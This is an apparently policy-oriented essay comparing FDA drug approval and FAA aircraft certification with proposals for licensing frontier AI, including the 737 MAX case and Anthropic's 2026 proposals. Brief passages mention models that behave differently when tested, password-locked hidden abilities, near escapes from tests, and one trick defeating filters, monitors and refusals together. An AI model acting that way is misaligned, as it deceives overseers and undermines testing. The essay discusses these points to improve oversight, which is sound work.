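Suppose a company has found a molecule that might prevent migraines. It gives the molecule to animals to find out which doses are poisonous and which organs they damage. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to stop them or demand changes. An ethics board must approve the plan too.

The company and the agency also agree on an endpoint, the measure of the drug's success. For the migraine drug, it might be the number of days with a headache each month. In the main trials, half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. If the patients on the drug have two fewer headache days a month than those on the placebo, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the drug has met its endpoint. Some outcomes take years to appear, so the FDA may accept a substitute,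 such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival.

The trials usually have three phases. The success rates below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 study by two research firms and BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association.

| Stage | People in the trial | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
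|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | To check safety and find a dose | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | To see whether the drug works, and its side effects | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Up to 3,000 patients | One to four years | To confirm the benefit and find less common reactions | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Six to ten months, after a 60-day check that the application is complete | To weigh all the evidence | 91% are approved |

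Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 trials, about 52 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3, nine reach the FDA's reviewers and eight reach the market. Most drugs that fail do so before the FDA makes its final decision. Successful drugs take an average of about ten and a half years to go from the first human trial to approval. Estimates of the cost of developing one, including the failures, run from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Most of the burden comes from the trials. The fee for reviewing a full application is small by comparison, at about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year.

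The application is very long. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. FDA staff examine the trial data and may inspect the company's records. In difficult cases, the agency consults a committee of outside scientists and patients' representatives. The FDA then either approves the drug or refuses and explains what evidence is missing.

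The FDA approves a drug for a particular indication, meaning a disease and a group of patients, such as migraine in adults. The label gives the indication, the dose and the known risks, and the company may promote the drug only for the approved use. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses. So even a drug has no strictly fixed use, but someone with medical training decides who gets it.

After approval, companies must report harmful reactions, and doctors and patients can report them through the MedWatch system. The FDA can add a warning to the label, restrict the drug or have it withdrawn. It often asks for further studies, but it has less leverage once the company is selling the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised.

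### What a trial of 3,000 patients can miss

Suppose the migraine drug occasionally destroys a patient's liver, and the probability for each patient is p. The probability that none of n patients suffers this harm is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest risk that could plausibly have stayed hidden, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

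p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true risk may be zero, but the trial cannot show that. If two million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could have liver failure, which would still be consistent with the trial's result. If the trial had 3,000 patients but half received a placebo, only 1,500 took the drug, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

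To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients on the drug, far more than a normal Phase 3 trial includes. Very rare harms therefore usually become known only after a drug goes on sale.

A drug's harm can also go unnoticed when the illness it causes is already common. The painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller, because many elderly people have heart attacks anyway. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

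Testing an AI model on one request costs much less than enrolling one patient in a trial, so testers can send it three million requests. If none produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in a million on the rate of such answers. The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Patients in a good trial are fairly similar to those who will take the drug, but AI tests may not resemble later use, because attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers did not think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Failures can also spread in a way that a drug's side effects do not, because an attacker who finds a request that defeats a model's safeguards can publish it for thousands of others to use.

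### Harmful approvals and harmful delays

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can delay or reject a good one. Demanding longer trials reduces harmful approvals but makes patients wait longer for good drugs. Better tests, or more staff to read the results, can reduce both kinds of error.

In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often safety problems emerge after approval. Of the 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 had been withdrawn, given a new warning of the most serious kind or covered by a safety announcement by 2017. Only three were withdrawn. Most of the others were probably still worth using for the right patients, so a later warning does not show that the approval was wrong. But doctors had prescribed them for years without knowing about some of the risks.

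The harm from delay is harder to measure, because nobody knows which patients a missing drug would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had begun to fall before the 1962 law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, so Peltzman had to estimate what would have happened without the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a formula that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the later years, the formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall.

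Having fewer drugs would not hurt patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen once doctors had some experience with them. He found that it had fallen very little. He concluded that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. These figures leave out any gain in safety, which he discussed separately and more tentatively.

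At Senate hearings in 1973, which Seidman describes, FDA officials answered that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, and that the law had therefore mostly stopped unimportant ones. Peltzman later replied that the agency's choice of "important" drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a decline. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, objected to judging drugs by their sales, since doctors often prescribed drugs that experts thought they should rarely use.

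A later review gives Nelson's objection some support. According to an FDA chronology, the agency commissioned the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 to examine 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That is far more waste than Peltzman's method suggests, unless the ineffective drugs sold very little. His estimate of the missing drugs also relies on a formula based on only 15 years of data. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, but how much patients lost as a result is much less certain.

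Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman refused to give a list, since he was not a pharmacologist and many of the missing drugs had never been developed. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser, and found that British doctors had useful drugs years earlier than American doctors. One sceptical FDA official was partly responsible for the delay in heart medicine, and the agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. By 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau had retracted its earlier denials of a lag.

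Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, shows how hard the judgement in this dispute is. Peltzman mentioned it at the hearings. It had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than its American alternative, but was later found to damage some patients' eyes, and a few went blind. The manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975.

The fees introduced in 1992 made reviews faster without formally changing the standard of evidence, which provides another test. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. But deadlines can also rush decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely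 to have safety problems later. After the FDA disputed their data, they corrected some of it but kept their conclusion. Hiring more staff therefore seems a better way to reduce delays than setting strict deadlines.

Officials also have reasons to prefer delay. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings about bad approvals were too frequent to count. People harmed by a drug can testify, but patients who die waiting for one usually never learn that it existed. An AI regulator would face the same imbalance. If it held back a model that could find security flaws, hospitals hacked in the meantime might never connect the attack with the delay.

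How a regulator should weigh the risk of a harmful approval against the harm of delay depends on what a model can do. A ten-month review would be excessive for a model used for ordinary office work, because developers now release new models every few months and customers would always be using an old one. But if a model could help cause a pandemic, a harmful approval would be far worse than the worst drug disaster, and the regulator could not undo the harm by withdrawing the product.

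### The Ada Lovelace Institute's version for AI

In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published *Safe before sale*, in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop worked out how FDA-style rules might apply to AI. They interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature. Their main precedent was the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, the riskiest class, which includes some software. They considered general-purpose models at least as complex as these devices and more novel, with risks that might be just as severe.

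The paper illustrates the device process with imaginary software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. The developer agrees on a trial with the FDA, tests the software on 50 patients in each of 15 clinics, and aims for 98% accuracy. After approval, the FDA checks a sample of patient data every six months. The developer may update the software without a new approval if the changes follow a plan the agency accepted in advance.

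Under Stein and Dunlop's scheme, a company planning a successor to GPT-4 would go through these stages:

1. **Before training.** The company notifies the regulator of any large training run and documents its data. A register of AI chips helps the regulator find runs that nobody has reported.
2. **Before release.** Outside auditors examine the model, and the company reports dangerous results from its own tests. It may also try the model with a small group of users under the regulator's supervision.
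3. **At release.** The regulator reviews all this evidence, and the company may not make the model widely available without approval.
4. **In risky uses.** An electricity company that wants the model to help run its grid needs a further approval from the energy regulator. This is quicker than starting from nothing, because the model has already been approved once.
5. **After release.** Companies report incidents and near misses. The regulator can demand evidence, and developers must restrict or withdraw a model that proves harmful.

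Developers above a certain size would pay part of the cost through compulsory fees, as drug companies do. The regulator would examine the important evidence itself. That is considerably better than schemes in which a company hires an auditor and nobody in government checks the auditor's work.

Stein and Dunlop placed the main approval just before wide release because they thought a regulator should act once it can identify a risk but before the risk spreads. This timing makes sense for preventing misuse by the public, but it is too late to stop theft or dangerous internal use. The regulator would at least know that the model existed.

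The main gap in the scheme is the lack of a defined test for approval. The paper proposes that approval should depend at first on openness and exploratory evidence, with fixed thresholds to follow once researchers have developed good standards. Until then, a regulator could reject a model for unconvincing evidence, but a company would have little idea what evidence would be enough. The FDA also started with an undefined standard, since the 1938 Act simply required drugs to be safe, but its officials could at least recognise when a drug had poisoned a patient.

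The paper acknowledges the FDA's weaknesses. High costs favour large companies, so the paper suggests easier rules for small companies with few users, though a model with few users can still be very dangerous. The FDA has also relied on advisers with conflicts of interest, such as the consulting firm McKinsey, which advised it on opioid policy while working for companies that sold opioids.

Another weakness is that the FDA clears many medium-risk devices because they are similar to a device already on sale, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier one. After several rounds, the newest device can be quite different from the one originally tested. The "safe reference model" exemption in Europe's code of practice also relies on comparison, but its conditions limit this kind of drift.

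By December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had adopted the release approval that Stein and Dunlop proposed. Some of the related measures were in place, such as incident reporting in Europe and several American states.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell argue that drug approval works because compulsory testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A company that needs the regulator's consent will run the tests the regulator wants. It will also behave well after approval, since it has more drugs in development and wants quick decisions on them. This incentive should work at least as well on AI companies, which release new products much more often.

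Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about the other conditions. A regulator must know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, while developers and customers keep changing a model. The FDA's advance plans for software changes would help with the developer's own updates, but not with an open model, which thousands of outsiders can change without telling anyone.

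A drug's approved indication also gives the FDA a specific benefit to weigh against the risks. The migraine drug is meant to prevent headaches in adults, which justifies a small risk of nausea but not a large risk of liver failure. A general-purpose model has no single indication. The same skill at finding software flaws helps a hospital protect its computers and a criminal attack them. A patient has agreed to take a drug and normally receives both its benefits and its side effects, whereas most victims of a cyberattack or pandemic that a model helped cause would never have used the model.

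The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications best and could be unworkable for the underlying models. Stein and Dunlop would review applications as well, but they argue that some risks have already spread by the time an application is reviewed. Each argument is sound for a different kind of danger. A health regulator can judge a medical chatbot by the advice it gives patients, but a regulator has to check the model itself for help with biological weapons, because no company would apply for permission to sell that use.

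There is also no agreed endpoint for a model's safety. Drug reviewers know from long experience that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell point out that nobody can list everything a frontier model might do wrong, or give reliable probabilities even for the dangers on the list. They compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' tests of financial institutions did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

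For some dangers, researchers could run something close to a drug trial. They could give half of a group of biology students the model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how well each half completes a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. The difference would measure how much the model helps. But somebody would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, and researchers would learn little from the result about experts or about a model that acts without human help.

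AI development is also more dangerous than drug development and easier to hide. A drug that fails its trials normally goes unused, while someone could steal an unapproved model or its developer could use it. Drug companies can't easily conceal a new product, because they need hospitals to run trials, doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it. AI developers don't depend on a comparable network, although the owners of large data centres could detect big training runs. A country could also attract developers by approving models more easily. This did not happen with medicines in the long run, and Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation gradually moved towards the stricter American standard.

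They conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but could develop. The main obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk. They suggest learning from lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting, much as American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over new drugs.

This is reasonable advice for most AI products. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Congress acted in 1938 only after 107 people had died. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that recovery from the worst AI risks might be impossible, so a government that waits for a similar disaster before giving its regulator a veto could act too late.

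## Aviation: the certification of aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliner designs on the basis of detailed engineering rules, mathematical analysis and flights by a few test aircraft. It relies on these methods because an airliner can't be tested like a medicine, which the company gives to thousands of volunteers before approval so that regulators can see how often it harms people. The FAA's record is excellent, and Dario Amodei wants AI regulation to follow its example. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

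### From 1926 to the Federal Aviation Act

In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Aviation companies asked Congress for federal rules because they thought the industry could not grow until the public trusted it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to certify aircraft, license pilots and set traffic rules. The department approved its first design, a small biplane called the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. Aviation regulators could therefore veto new designs almost from the start, unlike drug regulators.

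The department also ran the beacons that guided pilots, so after an accident it might have to investigate itself. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. President Roosevelt split the authority in 1940. One part certified aircraft and controlled traffic, and the other, the Civil Aeronautics Board, wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and decided which airlines could fly where.

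In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two more airliners collided with military jets in the spring of 1958. The Federal Aviation Act, which President Eisenhower signed that August, gave one independent agency control of safety rules, certification and air traffic. In 1967 the agency became part of the new Department of Transportation and was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Accident investigation went to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

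### Three certificates

A new airliner needs three certificates before it can carry passengers:

| Certificate | What it covers | What the FAA must find |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | A design | It meets the safety requirements |
| Production certificate | A manufacturer and its factories | They can build copies that match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | A single aircraft | It matches the design and is in safe condition |

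For the type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements that this design must meet. Most come from federal rules and are very specific. *Certified Safe* gives the example of emergency lights, which must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

If a design has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks. Boeing's 777X has wingtips that fold up so that it fits at airport gates, and the FAA required safeguards against taking off with the tips folded.

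The manufacturer then writes a plan for showing that the aircraft meets each requirement. Engineers bend a real wing until it carries one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. In 2006, Airbus evacuated 873 people from an A380 in 78 seconds. After the company "shows" compliance, the FAA "finds" whether the aircraft complies, partly by having its own pilots fly it.

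A manufacturer that changes an old design can usually amend the existing type certificate. The parts it leaves unchanged may remain under older rules. This saves much repeated work, but after several amendments an aircraft can combine new technology with requirements from decades earlier.

The FAA keeps its authority over an aircraft after approving it. If a fault appears, it can ground the whole fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, which obliges every owner to inspect or repair the aircraft. The FAA does not charge American manufacturers for type certification, but they pay for the tests. Congress funds the agency, largely from taxes on tickets and fuel.

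### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA's guidance sorts failures by their consequences. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft is catastrophic, and each such failure should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹. The number came from a rough calculation:

1. Experience suggested about one serious accident in every million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
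2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents (10⁻⁷).
3. An airliner might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so each should account for no more than a hundredth of that figure (10⁻⁹).

Testing cannot confirm such a small number. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without the failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours, and a test programme usually lasts a few thousand.

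Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Imagine an aircraft with two control computers, either of which can fly it alone, and suppose that each has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is:

(3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is just within the limit. But if one computer failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a leak that soaks them, the chance is at least:

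(3 × 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁸

This is 30 times the limit. Engineers therefore look hard for shared causes, and give the two computers separate wiring and power.

Software fits this method badly because it does not wear out. A programming error is in every copy from the first flight and causes problems whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For critical software, regulators look at how the developer worked instead of asking for a failure rate. The developer must trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test every decision the code can make.

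A frontier model is much harder to analyse than an aircraft, because no engineer wrote its billions of weights to meet a requirement and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could fail. Two copies of the same model can't serve as independent checks on each other, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Searching for shared causes of failure would still be useful. If a developer relies on a filter, a monitor and the model's own refusals, an auditor should ask whether one trick could defeat all three.

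### Learning from accidents and near misses

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents, publishes their probable cause and recommends improvements, but it cannot change a rule or fine anyone. Because it does not make the rules, it can criticise the FAA without judging its own work. Manufacturers, airlines and unions lend experts to help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. Lawyers may not use its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

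Aviation also has a system for reporting near-accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system excludes crimes and accidents.

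Aviation's system for reporting near misses works because pilots send their reports to an agency that cannot punish them. The American state laws on frontier AI focus on serious incidents and whistleblowers, and do not create a comparable service for routine near misses. An engineer whose model almost escaped from a test might have little reason to tell anyone outside the company.

Airline travel has become much safer. The insurer Allianz put the American rate at about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when jets were new, and at less than two a decade later. In 2024 *Certified Safe* cited only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes several fatal crashes of cargo aircraft.

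On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the third fatal accident for American passenger airlines since 2010, a rate of about one in 50 million flights.

The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA's management of the airspace for the collision, because the FAA had allowed a helicopter route very close to the path of aircraft landing at the airport. The FAA had records from October 2021 to December 2024 showing 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but it did not act on them. It also both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety, a conflict of interest much like the one that troubled Congress in the 1930s. The collision is not evidence that type certification failed, since the airliner's design did not cause it and the FAA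 does not certify Army helicopters.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the new version, the 737 MAX, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed such training.

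The FAA has never had enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, and Congress has let it delegate checks to private individuals since 1950. For decades the FAA chose which of a manufacturer's engineers would act on its behalf. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer chose and managed them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees who did this work reported possible undue pressure.

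The first version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. On that understanding, FAA officials agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not know this. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, learned of the change in November 2016. He told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

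The safety analysis was also wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The rules allowed this because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, and so did not treat such a failure as catastrophic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Boeing described the result as catastrophic but did not report this to the FAA.

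On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A few weeks later, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days after that, until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to use two sensors and to act only once in response to each high reading, and pilots now train for it in a simulator.

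Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made four main changes to delegation:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must approve each employee who carries out checks on its behalf.
- Managers may not interfere with those employees.
- The FAA may not delegate checks on new critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react.

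The results have been mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but not ended them. A month earlier a fuselage panel had blown out of a new MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the accident showed that a sound design helps little if the factory does not follow it. The FAA limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors. It has also become slower to approve designs. Two further versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were years late and still uncertified at the end of 2025.

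Better disclosure alone would not have corrected a requirement based on unrealistic assumptions about pilots, although the 737 MAX case is usually described as one of deception. House of Representatives investigators were especially troubled that Boeing and the FAA both considered the aircraft compliant with the rules. An AI model could likewise pass every test on a regulator's list and still be dangerous if the people who wrote the list misjudged how users would behave.

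### *Certified Safe*: type certification for AI

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador adapted the FAA's procedure to frontier models almost document by document. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company planned to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The process has five phases, from the first design ideas to use by the public. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would report the figure to the agency and then take these steps:

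1. **Training authorisation.** The company describes its data, design, safeguards and security, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and outside experts must approve the application before training starts.
2. **Monitored training.** The company tests the model at those points. Meanwhile it and the agency write the certification basis and agree on a test for each requirement.
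3. **Showing compliance.** The company runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the tests and may add its own.
4. **Deployment card.** If the board is satisfied, it issues a card that says where and how the company may use the model. Any other use is illegal, including use by the company's own staff.
5. **Continued safety.** The company reports incidents and tests the model again as new techniques appear. The agency inspects its premises and can suspend the certificate.

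The predictions in the first step are the best idea in the scheme. Suppose the company expects a score of 40% to 50% on a hacking test halfway through training, and the model scores 65%. The company must then revise its later estimates and may have to improve its security, and the board can stop the run. The company has a reason to predict accurately, because a low estimate risks a delay and a high one means paying for security the model does not need. The regulator also learns early when a model is developing faster than expected.

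The scheme also saves time by planning the tests during the months of training. But it assumes that a company trains a model once, tests it and releases it. After any further training, the company would have to repeat a large sample of the tests. If a model failed a requirement, the company might prefer to ask for a card that allowed fewer uses.

Salvador examines a dozen practical difficulties and considers five of them "deep", meaning that approval may not work unless researchers solve them:

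- **Secret use.** A company could use an uncertified model internally, or certify one model and release another. It could also train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password.
- **Writing the requirements.** Regulators know the ways in which aircraft fail from decades of accidents. With AI they may plan only for harms as bad as those they have already seen.
- **Proving compliance.** Many requirements may have no reliable test.
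- **The compute threshold.** Salvador cites an estimate that a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP would cost over $150 million to train in 2024 but only $1 million in 2028. Besides missing models trained with more efficient algorithms, a fixed threshold would cover many more companies as computing power became cheaper.
- **Delay.** A slow process could cost the United States its lead over China.

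The second and third are the most serious because the whole procedure depends on them. A secret sample of tests would catch a company that invented its results but would not reveal a danger missing from the list.

Staffing may be another difficulty, though Salvador is unsure. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI regulator would have fewer products to check, and Salvador suggests that it could pass much of the work to applicants, for example by using automated tests from trusted developers. Such delegation would need at least the protections that Congress added after the MAX crashes.

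Salvador also suggests that Boeing's conduct reflects how rarely an aircraft maker certifies a completely new design. Drug companies behave well partly because they will soon need another approval. An AI developer would also need approvals often, but one that thought it was close to an enormously valuable model might still risk cheating.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan for federal tests without a veto, Anthropic proposed rules that could include one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. He said Anthropic had supported only disclosure rules in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, but that the hacking skills of its Mythos model had changed his mind.

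The company's detailed plan is more cautious than the essay. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The revenue and spending tests would exempt small companies, even one that made an open model more dangerous.

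Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate them and assign the best ones at random, perhaps paying them from a common fund. This is close to the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic would also let a government agency do the evaluations once the agency had the expertise.

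For blocking a dangerous model, Anthropic gives legislators a set of options. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

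The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies. It would have to treat all developers alike, and it might have no right to act on its own judgement of the risk.

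The last limit would make the agency much weaker than the FAA. Suppose the company and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, but a government scientist finds that it gives real help with a pathogen. The agency could challenge the evaluator's competence or access, but it could not use the scientist's finding to stop the model. This would repeat the weakness of the MAX certification, in which the regulator relied on analysis it had not done itself. Anthropic's worry about arbitrary power is reasonable, especially since the government had used export controls against the company that month. A quick appeal to a court would address that worry with less risk to safety.

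The framework also lacks the main feature of type certification, which is approval before use. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has issued a certificate, but under Anthropic's plan a developer could release a model without waiting for the agency's decision. The agency could then only do something like grounding an aircraft already in service, which would come too late once an open model had been released.

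### Amodei's additions of November 2026

By the autumn Amodei also wanted to regulate the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company, coordination among democracies, and talks with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes another of his ideas, under which a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance without evidence of particular safety properties.

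Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into five principles for a law at the end of November:

1. **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. **Compulsory testing** by the government or by organisations it licenses, with power to block a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators** in every frontier company.
4. **A waiting period** of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
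5. **Control of the industry's pace**, either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

These principles go further than the June framework. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could also block a model's training and internal use, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would close the gap left by most rules, which apply only at release. For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers blocking models with inadequate safeguards to limiting computing power, according to the Russian news report *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). A limit on computing power would slow everyone equally, while blocking inadequately safeguarded models would reward a company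 for improving its safeguards.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of some of these measures. It now waits 14 days before a new model may do research on improving later ones, while the shortest period Amodei wants in law is 60 days. It also postponed the training of its next model from November to January. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is so, a company can hardly wait 60 days unless its competitors do too, which is a good argument for a law.

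David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, but the June framework would exempt most of those models. Sacks had made a different objection in August, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that models would wait in a queue for approval, as drivers do at a licensing office, and pointed out that the FAA takes years to approve a product. He is right about aircraft. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and in late 2025 did not expect to deliver one before 2027, although much of that delay was Boeing's own fault. An AI regulator would have to work far faster than the FAA, and so would need many more experts for each product.

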